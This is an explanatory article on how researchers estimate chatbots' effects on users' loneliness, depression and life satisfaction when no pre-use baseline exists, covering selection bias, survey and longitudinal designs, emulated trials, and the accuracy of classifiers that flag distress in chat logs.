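# Measuring how chatbots affect users' wellbeing when no earlier baseline exists

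## What would it mean for a chatbot to change someone's wellbeing?

A chatbot is a program that holds a written or spoken conversation with its user. Current ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on large language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of it. ChatGPT came out in late 2022. By 2026 more than a billion people were using language models and similar tools, according to estimates that Hedrih (2026) cites in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Most of this use is practical. In an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, cited by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, only 1.9% of messages dealt with relationships or personal reflection. Still, some people bring their worries to a chatbot or think of it as a friend, and even practical use takes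 up time and replaces questions they might have asked a colleague. Psychologists, economists and chatbot developers have therefore begun to ask whether chatbots leave people better or worse off.

Wellbeing in this research means roughly how satisfied people are with their lives, how they feel from day to day, and how connected they are to others. Researchers routinely measure it, mostly by asking people. But hardly anyone filled in a wellbeing questionnaire shortly before first using a chatbot, so most existing users lack this earlier measurement, called a pre-exposure baseline. A developer therefore cannot simply compare its users' wellbeing before and after they started. Without a baseline, researchers can still answer some causal questions but mostly cannot answer others, and telling them apart requires a few terms from statistics.

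### The outcome nobody sees

An imaginary user, Ana, scores 5 today on a loneliness scale that runs from 3 to 9. If she had never used a chatbot, she would score 6. The chatbot's causal effect on Ana is the difference, 5 − 6 = −1, so it has made her one point less lonely. The 6, which nobody can ever observe, is her counterfactual: what would have happened to the same person over the same time under a different exposure.

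Statisticians write Y(1) for a person's outcome with the exposure and Y(0) for the outcome without it, and call the pair potential outcomes. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, a chapter of the economist Scott Cunningham's textbook on causal inference, traces the notation to Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and gives Donald Rubin most of the credit for its spread. Only one of the two outcomes ever happens for each person, which Paul Holland named the fundamental problem of causal inference. Cunningham notes that collecting more data does not solve this problem, because at least half of the numbers needed do not exist.

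A person's earlier score also can't show what their score would have been without the chatbot. Suppose Ana scored 4 for loneliness two years ago, then started using a chatbot and moved to a city where she knew nobody. Her score rose to 5, which looks like harm, but without the chatbot it would have risen to 6. A baseline helps a great deal, but it is evidence about cause only when combined with some account of how people like Ana would have changed without the chatbot.

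### Why users and non-users differ anyway

Individual effects are out of reach, but averages over groups may not be. The obvious average to try is the gap between users and non-users. Write D = 1 for a user, D = 0 for a non-user, Y for the score a researcher actually observes, and E[…] for an average over a group. Then:

E[Y | D=1] − E[Y | D=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D=1] + (E[Y(0) | D=1] − E[Y(0) | D=0])

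or, in words, **observed gap = average effect on users + selection bias**.

Users' observed average is their average Y(1), and non-users' is their average Y(0). Adding and subtracting E[Y(0) | D=1], the average score users would have had without the chatbot, gives the right-hand side. Selection bias is the part of the gap between users and non-users that would exist even if the chatbot had no effect.

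For example, suppose users would average 5.0 on a loneliness scale without the chatbot, while non-users average 4.0. The chatbot lowers users' loneliness by 0.3, so they score 4.7. A survey then finds users 0.7 points lonelier than non-users, and a headline writer wrongly concludes that chatbots make people lonely. The 0.7 gap combines the chatbot's effect (−0.3) with a selection bias of 1.0, because lonelier people signed up. But the survey contains only the 4.7 and the 4.0, and the same gap would appear if the chatbot had no effect and the selection bias were 0.7, or if the chatbot raised loneliness by 0.7 and there were no selection bias. A survey ten times the size would estimate the gap more precisely but still couldn't separate the chatbot's effect from selection bias.

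This reversal of sign can also occur in real data. *The Experimental Ideal*, a draft textbook chapter by the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, uses a 2005 American health survey in which people rated their health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). Those who had spent a night in hospital in the past year reported worse health, averaging 2.79 against 2.07 for everyone else. The gap is more likely to arise because ill people go to hospital than because hospitals make people ill. Cunningham gives a starker, invented example of ten Covid patients and a doctor who knows exactly whom a ventilator will help. Ventilators add an average of 4.4 years to the lives of the five patients who get them, but these patients still live 0.4 years less on average than the other five, because without ventilators they would have lived 4.8 years less than the other five.

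This sort of selection into chatbot use apparently does occur. Hedrih describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries, which suggested that lonely people turn to chatbots for company and that this use may then make them lonelier. If both findings hold, the selection bias and the effect run in the same direction, and a raw comparison exaggerates a real harm. In the worked example, the raw comparison showed a harm that didn't exist. Researchers can't tell from the raw gap alone whether a harm is exaggerated or nonexistent.

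### What exactly is missing

"There is no baseline" can mean that a person's own earlier score is missing, that there is no group of people who have never used chatbots, or that there is no population record from before launch, such as an annual national survey. Different methods need different baselines. The table is about the hardest task, estimating how chatbots have affected people since they first appeared.

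| Method | Person's own earlier score | People who never used chatbots | Population record from before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of users and non-users, adjusted for other differences between them | Very useful, rarely available | Essential | Not necessary |
| Difference-in-differences: the change among users minus the change among non-users | Essential, unless group averages exist | Essential | Can supply the group averages |
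| Interrupted time series: level and trend after a date against the earlier trend | Not necessary | Not necessary | Essential |
| Synthetic control: an exposed place against a weighted average of unexposed places | Not necessary | Essential, as whole places or groups | Essential, for every place |
| Regression discontinuity: people just on either side of a cutoff for access | Not necessary | Essential, but only near the cutoff | Not necessary |
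| Randomised trial | Not necessary | Essential, as volunteers who have yet to start | Not necessary |

Chat logs provide none of the three, because a log begins with a person's first message. Rebuilding a baseline from old posts, medical records or memory is an attempt to fill in the table's column of earlier scores after the fact.

Population records are the most likely of the three to exist, but they average over everyone. If a chatbot raised loneliness by half a point in 5% of a country's adults, the national average would rise by only 0.025 points, which few surveys could detect. This concern is realistic, since OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) that emotionally expressive use was concentrated in a small group of users, and warned that averages across the platform may hide what happens to them.

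The requirements are less strict when the question is about a future change. A developer planning to replace a model in March can start measuring users' wellbeing in January and use people who keep the old model as the comparison group. It does not matter whether those people ever lived without chatbots.

A randomised trial gets by without earlier scores because chance decides who receives what. If a coin toss assigns people to use or not use a chatbot, the two groups would have had the same average outcome without it, apart from luck, and the selection-bias term is zero on average. The plain difference between the groups at the end is then an unbiased estimate, meaning that over many repetitions of the trial it would average out to the true effect. (People who drop out can spoil this.)

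A baseline adds precision. People differ a lot in how lonely they usually are, and adjusting for their starting scores removes the predictable part of that variation. In *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, the analysis plan for a large French trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) include the starting score in the main model and leave it out in a robustness check. They calculated that 4,000 people per group would let them detect an effect of about 0.06 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely scores vary between people) without adjusting for the baseline. If scores at the start and end correlate at r, the adjustment multiplies the variance of the estimate by about 1 − r². With r = 0.73, a published figure for loneliness measured a year apart, that factor is 0.47, and the smallest detectable effect falls from 0.06 to roughly 0.04 SD. Without the baseline, the same precision would require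 about twice as many people.

The word "baseline" can be misleading here because trials of existing users nearly always begin with a baseline survey, even though those people have been using chatbots for months or years. Their scores already reflect any effects the chatbots have had. The survey makes comparisons from that day on more precise, but it can't show what the users' wellbeing was before they started using chatbots.

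### Four different effects

An estimand is the exact effect a study tries to estimate, including what causes it, in whom, compared with what, and over what period. "The effect of chatbots on wellbeing" is too vague to be an estimand, and studies that seem to disagree are sometimes estimating different effects.

*Ever using against never using*, the comparison most people have in mind, compares existing users as they are now with the same people had they never started. *Stopping now* compares existing users who give up chatbots for a while with existing users who carry on. Zhao and colleagues studied stopping by paying ChatGPT users to abstain for two weeks or, in the control group, for a single day. They argue that surveys cannot separate a chatbot's effect from pre-existing differences, and that trials which introduce people to chatbots cover only new adopters. They also say that non-users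 are becoming scarce, which is another reason to study withdrawal.

The effect of stopping chatbot use is equal and opposite to the effect of ever having used one only if the effects of use reverse within the trial. Someone who let two friendships lapse over three years of asking a chatbot instead will not regain them in two weeks. Stopping may also cause problems, such as slower work, that were never part of the original effect.

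*Using more* means increasing use from its current level. Fréget and colleagues randomly assigned half of their French participants to hold at least one short conversation a day with a chatbot on personal matters for 28 days, while the rest went on as usual. Random assignment matters because people otherwise choose how much they use a chatbot. In a four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT, longer daily use was associated with worse outcomes, but the researchers had randomised the kind of chatbot and conversation, not the time spent, and OpenAI says these correlations are not causal. Comparing participants by what they chose to do can introduce selection bias even in a randomised trial.

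Comparing *one model version against another* keeps chatbot use constant and varies the product. The OpenAI and MIT trial did this with text, a neutral voice and a more engaging voice. In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) object that such studies have no group that abstains, so they cannot show how AI use itself affects people. They are right about this, and that little research compares using chatbots with abstaining. But a developer deciding whether to release a new model is choosing between versions, so it needs a comparison of versions, even though that would miss any harm that every version shares.

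A missing baseline is most damaging when estimating the effect of ever using a chatbot, because that effect depends on past events. Researchers cannot go back to collect earlier scores or randomise a decision people made in 2023. They can still find people who have never used a chatbot, but those people had their own reasons for not starting, which again introduces selection bias. Never-users may also have been affected indirectly if their friends and colleagues have all changed their habits. The effects of stopping, using more, or switching versions can be measured from the first day of the study. Past use has affected everyone's scores, but randomisation balances its influence across the groups.

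### The usual measures, and why they can disagree

*Life satisfaction* is normally measured with a single question that asks people to rate their life as a whole from 0 to 10. The question is inexpensive to ask, and national surveys often include it. Ruan and colleagues object that a summary score like this reveals little about a decline in one part of life when gains elsewhere offset it.

Loneliness researchers rely on the *UCLA Loneliness Scale*, whose revised form has 20 statements such as "I lack companionship" and "There are people I can turn to", each rated from never to often. Because that is too long for a telephone survey, Hughes, Waite and colleagues (2004), in *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys*, cut it to three questions about lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated. Each answer scores 1 to 3, so totals range from 3 to 9, as in the examples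 above. Many researchers call this version "UCLA-3", but its official name is the Three-Item Loneliness Scale, according to the UK Office for National Statistics guidance *Measuring loneliness*. Among 2,182 older Americans, Hughes and colleagues found a mean of 3.89 and an SD of 1.34, so the 0.3-point benefit in the worked example is about 0.22 SD. The mean is also close to the minimum of 3, so many people cannot score as less lonely than they already do.

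The PHQ-9 is a depression questionnaire. People report how often each of nine symptoms has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total of 0 to 27. In *The PHQ-9*, Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001) set thresholds at 5, 10, 15 and 20 for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. They checked the scores of 580 patients against interviews by mental health professionals. A score of 10 or more correctly identified 88% of those with major depression and wrongly flagged 12% of those without. Since only 41 of the 580 had major depression, about two thirds of the patients who scored 10 or more did not have it, so the share of chatbot users who score 10 or more is not the share who are depressed. Because the questions cover two weeks, someone who answers a week after a model change is also describing the week before it.

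*Time with other people* is behaviour, although researchers usually rely on people's own reports of it. The French trial counted lunches and dinners eaten alone in the past week, and meetings with friends or relatives from outside the household. Time with others does not track loneliness closely. Hughes and colleagues compared loneliness scores with indicators of objective isolation, such as marital status and living arrangements, and none explained more than 5% of the variation. Loneliness reflects the gap between the relationships people want and the ones they have, so it can also ease when a person comes to want less.

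So different measures of wellbeing can give different results without any of them being wrong. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) covers a study of first-year students in which a chatbot seemed to ease negative mood but did not change loneliness. When Zhao and colleagues had people give up AI, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD and social contact rose, but emotional state did not detectably change. In the French trial, the outcomes were all negative: Fréget and colleagues report more loneliness and depressive feeling, lower life satisfaction and more dinners alone in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026). Yet Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026) notes that the same participants rated the conversations as pleasant. Thumbs-up ratings, which developers have plenty of, are a poor substitute for any of these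 scales.

A steady loneliness score can miss a decline in someone's social life. Ruan and colleagues point out that a user may spend fewer hours with loved ones, or have fewer people to call when ill, before feeling any lonelier. This is a reason to measure social contact and loneliness separately. Some outcomes also suit only certain estimands. OpenAI and MIT measured emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. These outcomes work well enough for comparing two versions of a chatbot, but a person who has never used one has no meaningful score on either.

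## Can surveys of current users show the effect?

Much of the research on chatbots and wellbeing relies on surveys of people who already use them. These surveys can show which users are struggling and, if repeated, how users change after the first questionnaire. But to estimate the effect of starting to use a chatbot, researchers have to adjust statistically for the missing baseline, and that works only under assumptions that the survey data can't confirm.

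### What adjustment can do

Adjustment means comparing users with non-users who resemble them in other respects. The usual tool is regression, which fits an equation such as

Y = a + bD + cX + e

where Y (wellbeing) and D (use or non-use) are as before, X stands for characteristics the survey measured, such as age and relationship status, and e is everything else. The number b is the gap between users and non-users who have the same X. If single people are lonelier and also sign up more often, including relationship status in X removes that part of the selection bias.

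A confounder is something that influences both chatbot use and wellbeing. If the survey didn't measure it, its influence stays in b. So b is the chatbot's effect only if, among people with the same X, users would have fared the same as non-users had they not used chatbots.

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters. The survey included no non-users, so they compared different kinds of use. About 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. These people scored 0.48 points lower on a seven-point wellbeing scale than other users of similar age, gender, relationship status, length of use and intensity of use. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.25 to 0.70 points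 lower. More intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing, which may be partly because the intensity scale measured pride in using chatbots as well as time spent.

Reverse causation is a concern because unhappy people may turn to a chatbot for company. Zhang and colleagues list this and unmeasured confounders as limitations. Adjusting for age or gender doesn't help when wellbeing is itself a cause of use.

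Even when researchers have measured a possible confounder, they may not know whether to adjust for it. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship. In a model that included the size of people's social networks but left out intensity, the wellbeing gap was only 0.22 points. Which model is better depends on why the networks are small. If having few friends led people to the chatbot, network size is a confounder and the model should include it. If the chatbot displaced their friends, the small network is part of the harm, and adjusting for it hides that part. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations with a single survey taken after people already have small networks and have started using the chatbot.

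### When the first survey comes too late

Surveying the same people twice doesn't solve this if they were already using a chatbot at the first survey, because their earlier score is not a pre-exposure baseline. Suppose that starting to use a chatbot raises loneliness by 0.5 points in the first month, after which it stays level, and that loneliness doesn't change among similar non-users. Researchers first survey both groups when the users are in their sixth month, and again six months later.

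| Average loneliness (3 to 9) | Before first use | Month 1 | Month 6, first survey | Month 12, second survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Non-users | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Neither users nor non-users change between the two surveys, so the study finds no effect. That is correct for months six to twelve, but it leaves out the half-point increase in loneliness that the chatbot had already caused among users.

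Many researchers would instead compare the final scores while adjusting for the first ones. The adjusted gap is then

gap at month 12 − r × gap at month 6

where r is how strongly a person's first score predicts their second. With r = 0.73, the loneliness figure used earlier, this gives 0.5 − 0.73 × 0.5 = 0.14 points. The adjustment has removed nearly three quarters of a real effect. In this example the unadjusted gap of 0.5 happens to be correct, but only because the two groups started out equally lonely. In real data the month-six gap would contain both selection bias and the early effect, and adjusting for it takes out some of each.

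A study that starts late misses more of the effect when the effect appears quickly. If loneliness instead rose by 0.05 points every month for a year, a study of months six to twelve would still measure half of the rise.

A second problem is that people who had a bad experience may have left. Say 1,000 people start using a chatbot, and 200 of them become two points lonelier while the other 800 are unaffected. The average effect is 0.4 points. If 150 of the 200 quit before month six, a survey of current users can reach only the remaining 850, among whom the average effect is 0.12 points. Epidemiologists call this prevalent-user (existing-user) bias. It can also hide benefits, because the survey misses people who leaned on a chatbot after a breakup, felt better and stopped.

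Both problems apply to *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), Anthropic's study of people who use its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic surveyed users in March 2026 and again in September, and matched their answers to their usage records. Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026) reports that 2,192 people took part in March and 624, or 28%, in September. They were active, paying users, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？*, 2026). The study therefore excluded anyone who had cancelled before the March survey because they disliked how Claude affected them.

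How much people used Claude in its ordinary chat app was almost unrelated to their wellbeing. Faisal reports that intentional use, meaning using AI on purpose rather than out of habit, correlated with four measures of wellbeing: self-knowledge (0.36), relationships (0.29), feeling capable (0.21) and life satisfaction (0.17). Squaring these correlations shows that intentional use shares between about 3% and 13% of its variation with each measure. But people answered the questions about intention and wellbeing in the same survey, and someone who generally feels in control of their life might well score high on both, regardless of how Claude affects them.

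Just under 70% of the March group said life was going well or very well, which is close to the figure for the general public. That is mildly reassuring, but it isn't evidence that chatbots have no effect, because people who can afford a subscription might otherwise have been doing better than average.

Of the four wellbeing scores, only felt capability fell over the six months, from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale among the 624 people who answered twice. For the youngest users, aged 18 to 24, Faisal reports a fall of 0.27 in felt capability, while 凤凰网 reports the same fall on one question, about building new skills and knowledge. Because the study had no comparison group, it can't separate Claude's influence from whatever else changed between March and September. Anthropic points out that many young people start school or a new job in September.

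If anything, people whose use of Claude rose felt slightly more capable. 凤凰网 concludes from the usage data that using Claude had no causal connection with the decline. That goes too far, because the pattern could hide a harmful effect if people who were gaining confidence at work also started using Claude more. Anthropic is more careful and says it cannot tell whether AI use affects wellbeing, wellbeing affects AI use, or something else affects both. Its results are hard to compare with anyone else's because it wrote its own questions instead of using established scales.

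### Following people for a year

Researchers from the same group surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). All had used the platform for more than a month, and about half for more than a year. On average 12 months later, 439 of them answered a second survey, including 108 who had quit. The researchers kept the quitters in the main analysis and counted their use as zero, and the results held up when they left them out. The study could not include people who had quit before the first survey.

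Average agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" was 4.99 out of 7 among the 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 who returned for the second. People with higher wellbeing at the start were less likely to return, so the average would have dropped even if nobody's satisfaction had changed. Heavier users were also less likely to return. Most people who dropped out did so because they had stopped using Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them.

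To account for people who dropped out, Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction. It uses the original answers to estimate how likely each person was to return, then adds a term based on that estimate to the equation for wellbeing. The correction depends on a good model of why people drop out, and the researchers acknowledge that it can't remove bias from causes they did not observe.

In a study that surveyed people twice, a year apart, those who kept up intensive or companionable use had lower wellbeing at follow-up, even after adjustment for their first wellbeing score. Less time with other people in person statistically accounted for most of this. According to the paper's title, sustained AI companionship "predicts" lower wellbeing, but the evidence that the use came first is weaker than that word suggests. Intensity of use in the first survey had almost no direct association with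 wellbeing a year later (−0.03 on a standardised scale, p = 0.51). The finding relies on use reported at follow-up, in the same questionnaire as wellbeing and time with others. Someone who became depressed during the year might have stopped seeing friends and started talking to a chatbot more.

The researchers tested how much the timing mattered. They simulated each person's use at some point between the surveys as a mixture of the two reported levels, and reran the models with different mixtures. The association with lower wellbeing never changed sign, but it weakened as the mixture gave more weight to the level reported in the first survey. Both a real effect of recent use and reverse causation would produce this pattern.

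### Which came first, loneliness or use?

With more surveys, researchers can test both directions at once. The usual method is a cross-lagged model, which predicts each survey's answers from those in the survey before:

loneliness now = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier use + other influences

use now = c × earlier use + d × earlier loneliness + other influences

If b is above zero, people who used chatbots more at one survey were lonelier at the next than people who had been equally lonely at the first but used them less. If d is above zero, lonelier people went on to use chatbots more.

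*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) reports the 12-month study of loneliness and chatbot use mentioned earlier. According to Hedrih, 2,149 people took at least one of the four surveys and 979 took all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% had used chatbots socially in the past four months, for example for regular conversation or advice on life decisions. People who felt more emotionally isolated reported more social use four months later, and more social use was followed by more isolation.

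The second result is the worrying one, but it is less secure than the first. When Folk and Dunn replaced emotional isolation with a broader measure of social connection, less connected people still went on to use chatbots more, but more use was not followed by less connection. They call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

There is also a well-known objection that ordinary cross-lagged models mix differences between people with changes within them. Suppose chatbots have no effect on anyone, but some people are lastingly lonelier than others and, for that reason, lastingly heavier users. If this lasting difference makes up half the variation in both loneliness and use, and the rest is temporary ups and downs, the model will estimate b at one third, although the true effect is zero. This happens because a single loneliness score is an imperfect measure of how lonely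 someone usually is, and their chatbot use adds information about it, so the equation gives weight to both.

One remedy is a random-intercept cross-lagged model, which estimates each person's usual levels of loneliness and chatbot use. Researchers can then test whether a person is lonelier than usual after a period of using the chatbot more than usual. This takes at least three surveys. Hedrih describes Folk and Dunn's participants as feeling more isolated after increasing their use. That claim is about change within people, so it needs this kind of model to support it.

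Comparing people with their own usual level does not remove temporary confounders, such as losing a job. Folk and Dunn asked about some of these, including breakups and moving house. The comparison also does not correct for the late baseline. If Ana became half a point lonelier in her first month of use, years before the first survey, that half point is now part of her usual level and the model subtracts it.

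### Imitating a trial

When epidemiologists can't settle a question with a real experiment, they sometimes use target trial emulation. They write down the trial they would like to run, then copy it as closely as they can with existing data. Researchers could use this method to estimate the effect of starting to use AI.

1. Choose who could enter the trial, such as adults who have not yet used AI.
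2. Define the options, for example starting to use AI several times a week or continuing without it.
3. Group people by what they actually did, and use weights to make the groups alike. If people with certain characteristics had a 20% chance of starting, each one who started counts as 1/0.2 = 5 people and each one who didn't counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25. Out of 100 such people, the 20 starters and the 80 others then both count as 100.
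4. Start the clock for everyone at the moment when they qualify and either start or don't.
5. Measure the same outcome in everyone on the same schedule, including people who quit.
6. Compare the groups as they were at the start. This gives the effect of starting, whether or not people kept it up, much like the intention-to-treat effect in a real trial (the effect of being assigned to a condition).

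The weights in step 3 can balance only what the researchers measured, so hidden confounders remain. The method is useful mainly because researchers must state who is being compared and when the comparison starts.

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, emulated a trial using three rounds of an American survey from June 2024 to January 2025. At baseline, 19,099 adults took part, of whom 2,862 used generative AI several times a week or more. Only 3,109 people, about 16%, returned for follow-up. After weighting, the difference between frequent users and other people in how much their scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire changed was −0.18 points (95% CI −0.94 to 0.59), where a positive number would have meant more depression among frequent users.

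This result is useful because snapshots had suggested something worse. Faisal mentions a Harvard-led study, published in January 2026, in which daily AI users were 30% more likely to have moderate depression. If the weighting worked, the interval makes an average harm of more than about 0.6 points on the 27-point scale unlikely. But a few people could still be seriously harmed, since five extra points for 5% of users would raise the average by only 0.25 points, well inside the interval. Perlis and colleagues looked for groups with different effects and found no significant evidence of any, but they say they can't exclude harm to vulnerable people.

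However, the researchers counted people as exposed if they already used AI frequently at baseline, about a year and a half after ChatGPT came out. Some of these people may have been using it all that time, so their first PHQ-9 score could already include an effect. People who had tried AI and given it up would have counted as infrequent users. The researchers conclude that AI use is "unlikely to cause increased depressive symptoms among most US adults", but they have better evidence that frequent users did not get worse, relative to other people, over the following months.

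Restricting the emulation to new users would fix much of this. Researchers would take people who reported no AI use in one round of a survey, find those who had started by the next, and compare them with people who still had not. The earlier score would then be a baseline from before they used AI, and new users who quit quickly would stay in the analysis. Surveys like Folk and Dunn's may already include suitable people, at least for studying social use, since around 70% of participants in each round reported no social use in the previous four months.

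Following only new users means a smaller sample and a narrower question. People who start in late 2026 are probably unlike those who signed up in 2023, so their experience is weak evidence of how chatbots affected early adopters. A bad month might also lead someone both to try a chatbot and to score worse on the next survey. Folk and Dunn found that major life events weren't followed by more social use of chatbots, which eases this concern somewhat, but a list of events will miss a friendship that slowly goes wrong.

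### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Researchers can't adjust for something they didn't measure, but they can work out how powerful it would have to be to account for a result. In the simplest version of this sensitivity analysis,

bias = g × d

where g is how much the hidden factor changes wellbeing and d is how much more common it is among one group than the other, after the existing adjustments.

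A hidden factor might explain the 0.48-point gap in wellbeing between people who used Character.AI mainly for companionship and other users. If the factor lowered wellbeing by one point, it would have to be 48 percentage points more common among the companionship users to explain the whole gap. If it lowered wellbeing by two points, a difference of 24 percentage points would be enough. Being single went with 0.47 points lower wellbeing in the same model. A hidden factor of that strength could not quite explain the gap by itself, even if every companionship user had it and no other user did.

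The finding looks less robust when we consider the most likely hidden factor, which is how people felt before they first used the platform. Earlier wellbeing varies by degree, so d becomes the difference between the groups' average starting scores. Suppose each point of earlier wellbeing predicts 0.73 points of present wellbeing (borrowing the loneliness figure again). If companionship users started 0.48 / 0.73 = 0.66 points lower than the others, or about half an SD on this scale, that would explain the entire gap without any effect of companionship use. If each point predicts only 0.5 points, the starting difference would have to be nearly a full point. Half an SD does not seem far-fetched, given Folk and Dunn's evidence that isolated people turn to chatbots for company.

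The same arithmetic applies to a finding of no harm. Suppose that frequent AI users in the American survey had better jobs, in ways the weighting missed, and that without AI their PHQ-9 scores would have improved by 0.5 points more than other people's. Given the observed difference of −0.18, AI use would then have worsened their scores by 0.32 points.

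## How accurate are classifier labels on chat logs?

Chatbot developers have records of what their users typed, including users who would never answer a survey. Nobody can read millions of conversations, so developers use classifiers, programs (now often language models) that label conversations, for example as showing distress. The labels are sometimes wrong about what people typed, and when developers are looking for something rare, the wrongly flagged conversations can outnumber the real cases. How much a correct label reveals about someone's life outside the chat is a separate question.

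### From chat log to percentage

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), the full paper on the OpenAI and MIT research, compared a random sample of ChatGPT voice mode users with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 for voice messages on at least one day. Percentages from the power users apply only to very heavy users.

A plain random sample contains few examples of anything rare. At Pinterest, an image-sharing site, an older model gives each post a risk score, and riskier posts are more likely to enter the sample. Posts that were more likely to enter then count for less, so the estimate isn't biased. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, report that this made rule-breaking posts 6 to 11 times more common in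 the samples.

Next, researchers define the label, usually by writing a prompt. Phang and colleagues wrote 25 prompts, including one asking a language model whether the chatbot's message contains a pet name such as "honey". The model answers yes, no or unsure. To save computing time, they asked five broad questions first and skipped the detailed ones when the relevant broad answers were no. The detailed questions therefore couldn't catch conversations that the broad ones had wrongly ruled out.

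The alternative is to train a model on conversations with people whose condition is known. Tieleman, Bell and colleagues trained a language model to estimate PHQ-9 depression scores from a week of conversations with their company's mental health app (*Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, 2026). They started with 3,111 users who had filled in the questionnaire.

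Researchers also have to choose which unit of text to label and what score counts as a match. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, had a language model rate how well each message fitted a label, from 0 to 10. They required a score of at least 7 for most labels and at least 9 for those about self-harm and violence, since a higher cutoff produces fewer false alarms but more misses.

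Whether a classifier labels single messages or whole conversations matters because errors accumulate. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, and a single flagged message is enough to flag a user. If the errors are independent, each week it will wrongly flag about 0.5% of people who send 50 messages and 2% of people who send 200. Heavy users would then look more distressed just because they send more messages. Phang and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias for long conversations. Judging each message separately can also miss a slow decline, and OpenAI has said that signs of risk may be spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversation.

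Many developers then put the results through a privacy filter. In a project described in Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Claude read about 250,000 conversations for each of three outside research groups and answered the researchers' questions about them. The researchers received only totals and short descriptions of clusters of similar conversations, and the system dropped any cluster that was too small. This protects users, but the researchers couldn't check the labels against the conversations. They could only test their questions beforehand on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

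Anthropic warns that Claude will find a problem in every conversation if the question requires it to name one. Anthropic's published accuracy figures cover conversation topics, not users' emotional states, and the company advises against using the cluster descriptions to measure how common a harm is.

Finally, people label some of the same texts by hand to check the classifier's labels. *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* (2023) recommends labeling 250 to 1,250 random texts, and significantly more if under 1% are positive. If the true share is 0.15%, a random sample of 1,250 texts will contain about two positives, which is far too few to estimate how many positives the classifier misses.

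### Counting users in distress

Three rates describe how well a yes-or-no classifier works:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of true cases that it flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of everything else that it correctly leaves unflagged.
- **Precision** is the share of its flags that are correct.

A true case here is one that careful human readers would label the same way. Precision depends on how common true cases are, as well as on the classifier. This is why most patients who scored 10 or more in the PHQ-9 study did not have major depression.

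OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known estimates of how often such conversations occur in real use. The company wrote detailed guides to identifying them and reviewed its definitions with outside experts. It estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder, a technology news site, converted these shares to 1.2 million and 560,000 people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users.

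OpenAI was more cautious about its estimates than the headlines were, calling the analysis initial and saying the estimates "may change materially". It warned that when events are so rare, small differences in measurement can greatly affect the numbers. It also said that detecting a useful share of the real cases means tolerating some false alarms. But it did not publish its system's sensitivity or specificity, so outsiders can't work out how large the error might be.

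Suppose 1,500 of every million weekly users, or 0.15%, write about suicidal plans, and a classifier identifies such users with 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity. It would correctly flag 1,350 of them, but it would also flag 0.5% of the other 998,500 users, which is nearly 5,000 people. In total it would flag 0.63% of users, about four times the true share, and only 21% of its flags would be correct.

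### When a new model changes the error rate

An inflated figure might still be useful for spotting changes if the inflation stays constant, but a new model could alter it. Suppose the developer releases a model that more often replies to gloomy messages with questions about the user's safety. Because the classifier uses both sides of the conversation, these replies cause it to flag more harmless conversations, and its specificity falls from 99.5% to 99.3%.

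| Per million weekly users | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| True cases flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Other users wrongly flagged | 4,990 | 6,990 |
| All flagged users | 6,340 (0.63%) | 8,340 (0.83%) |
| Share of flags that are correct | 21% | 16% |

The number of flagged users rises by nearly a third, although just as many people are writing about suicide as before. A developer might wrongly conclude from this that the new model was putting people at risk. Conversely, a real increase could go unnoticed if the new model were slower to raise the subject.

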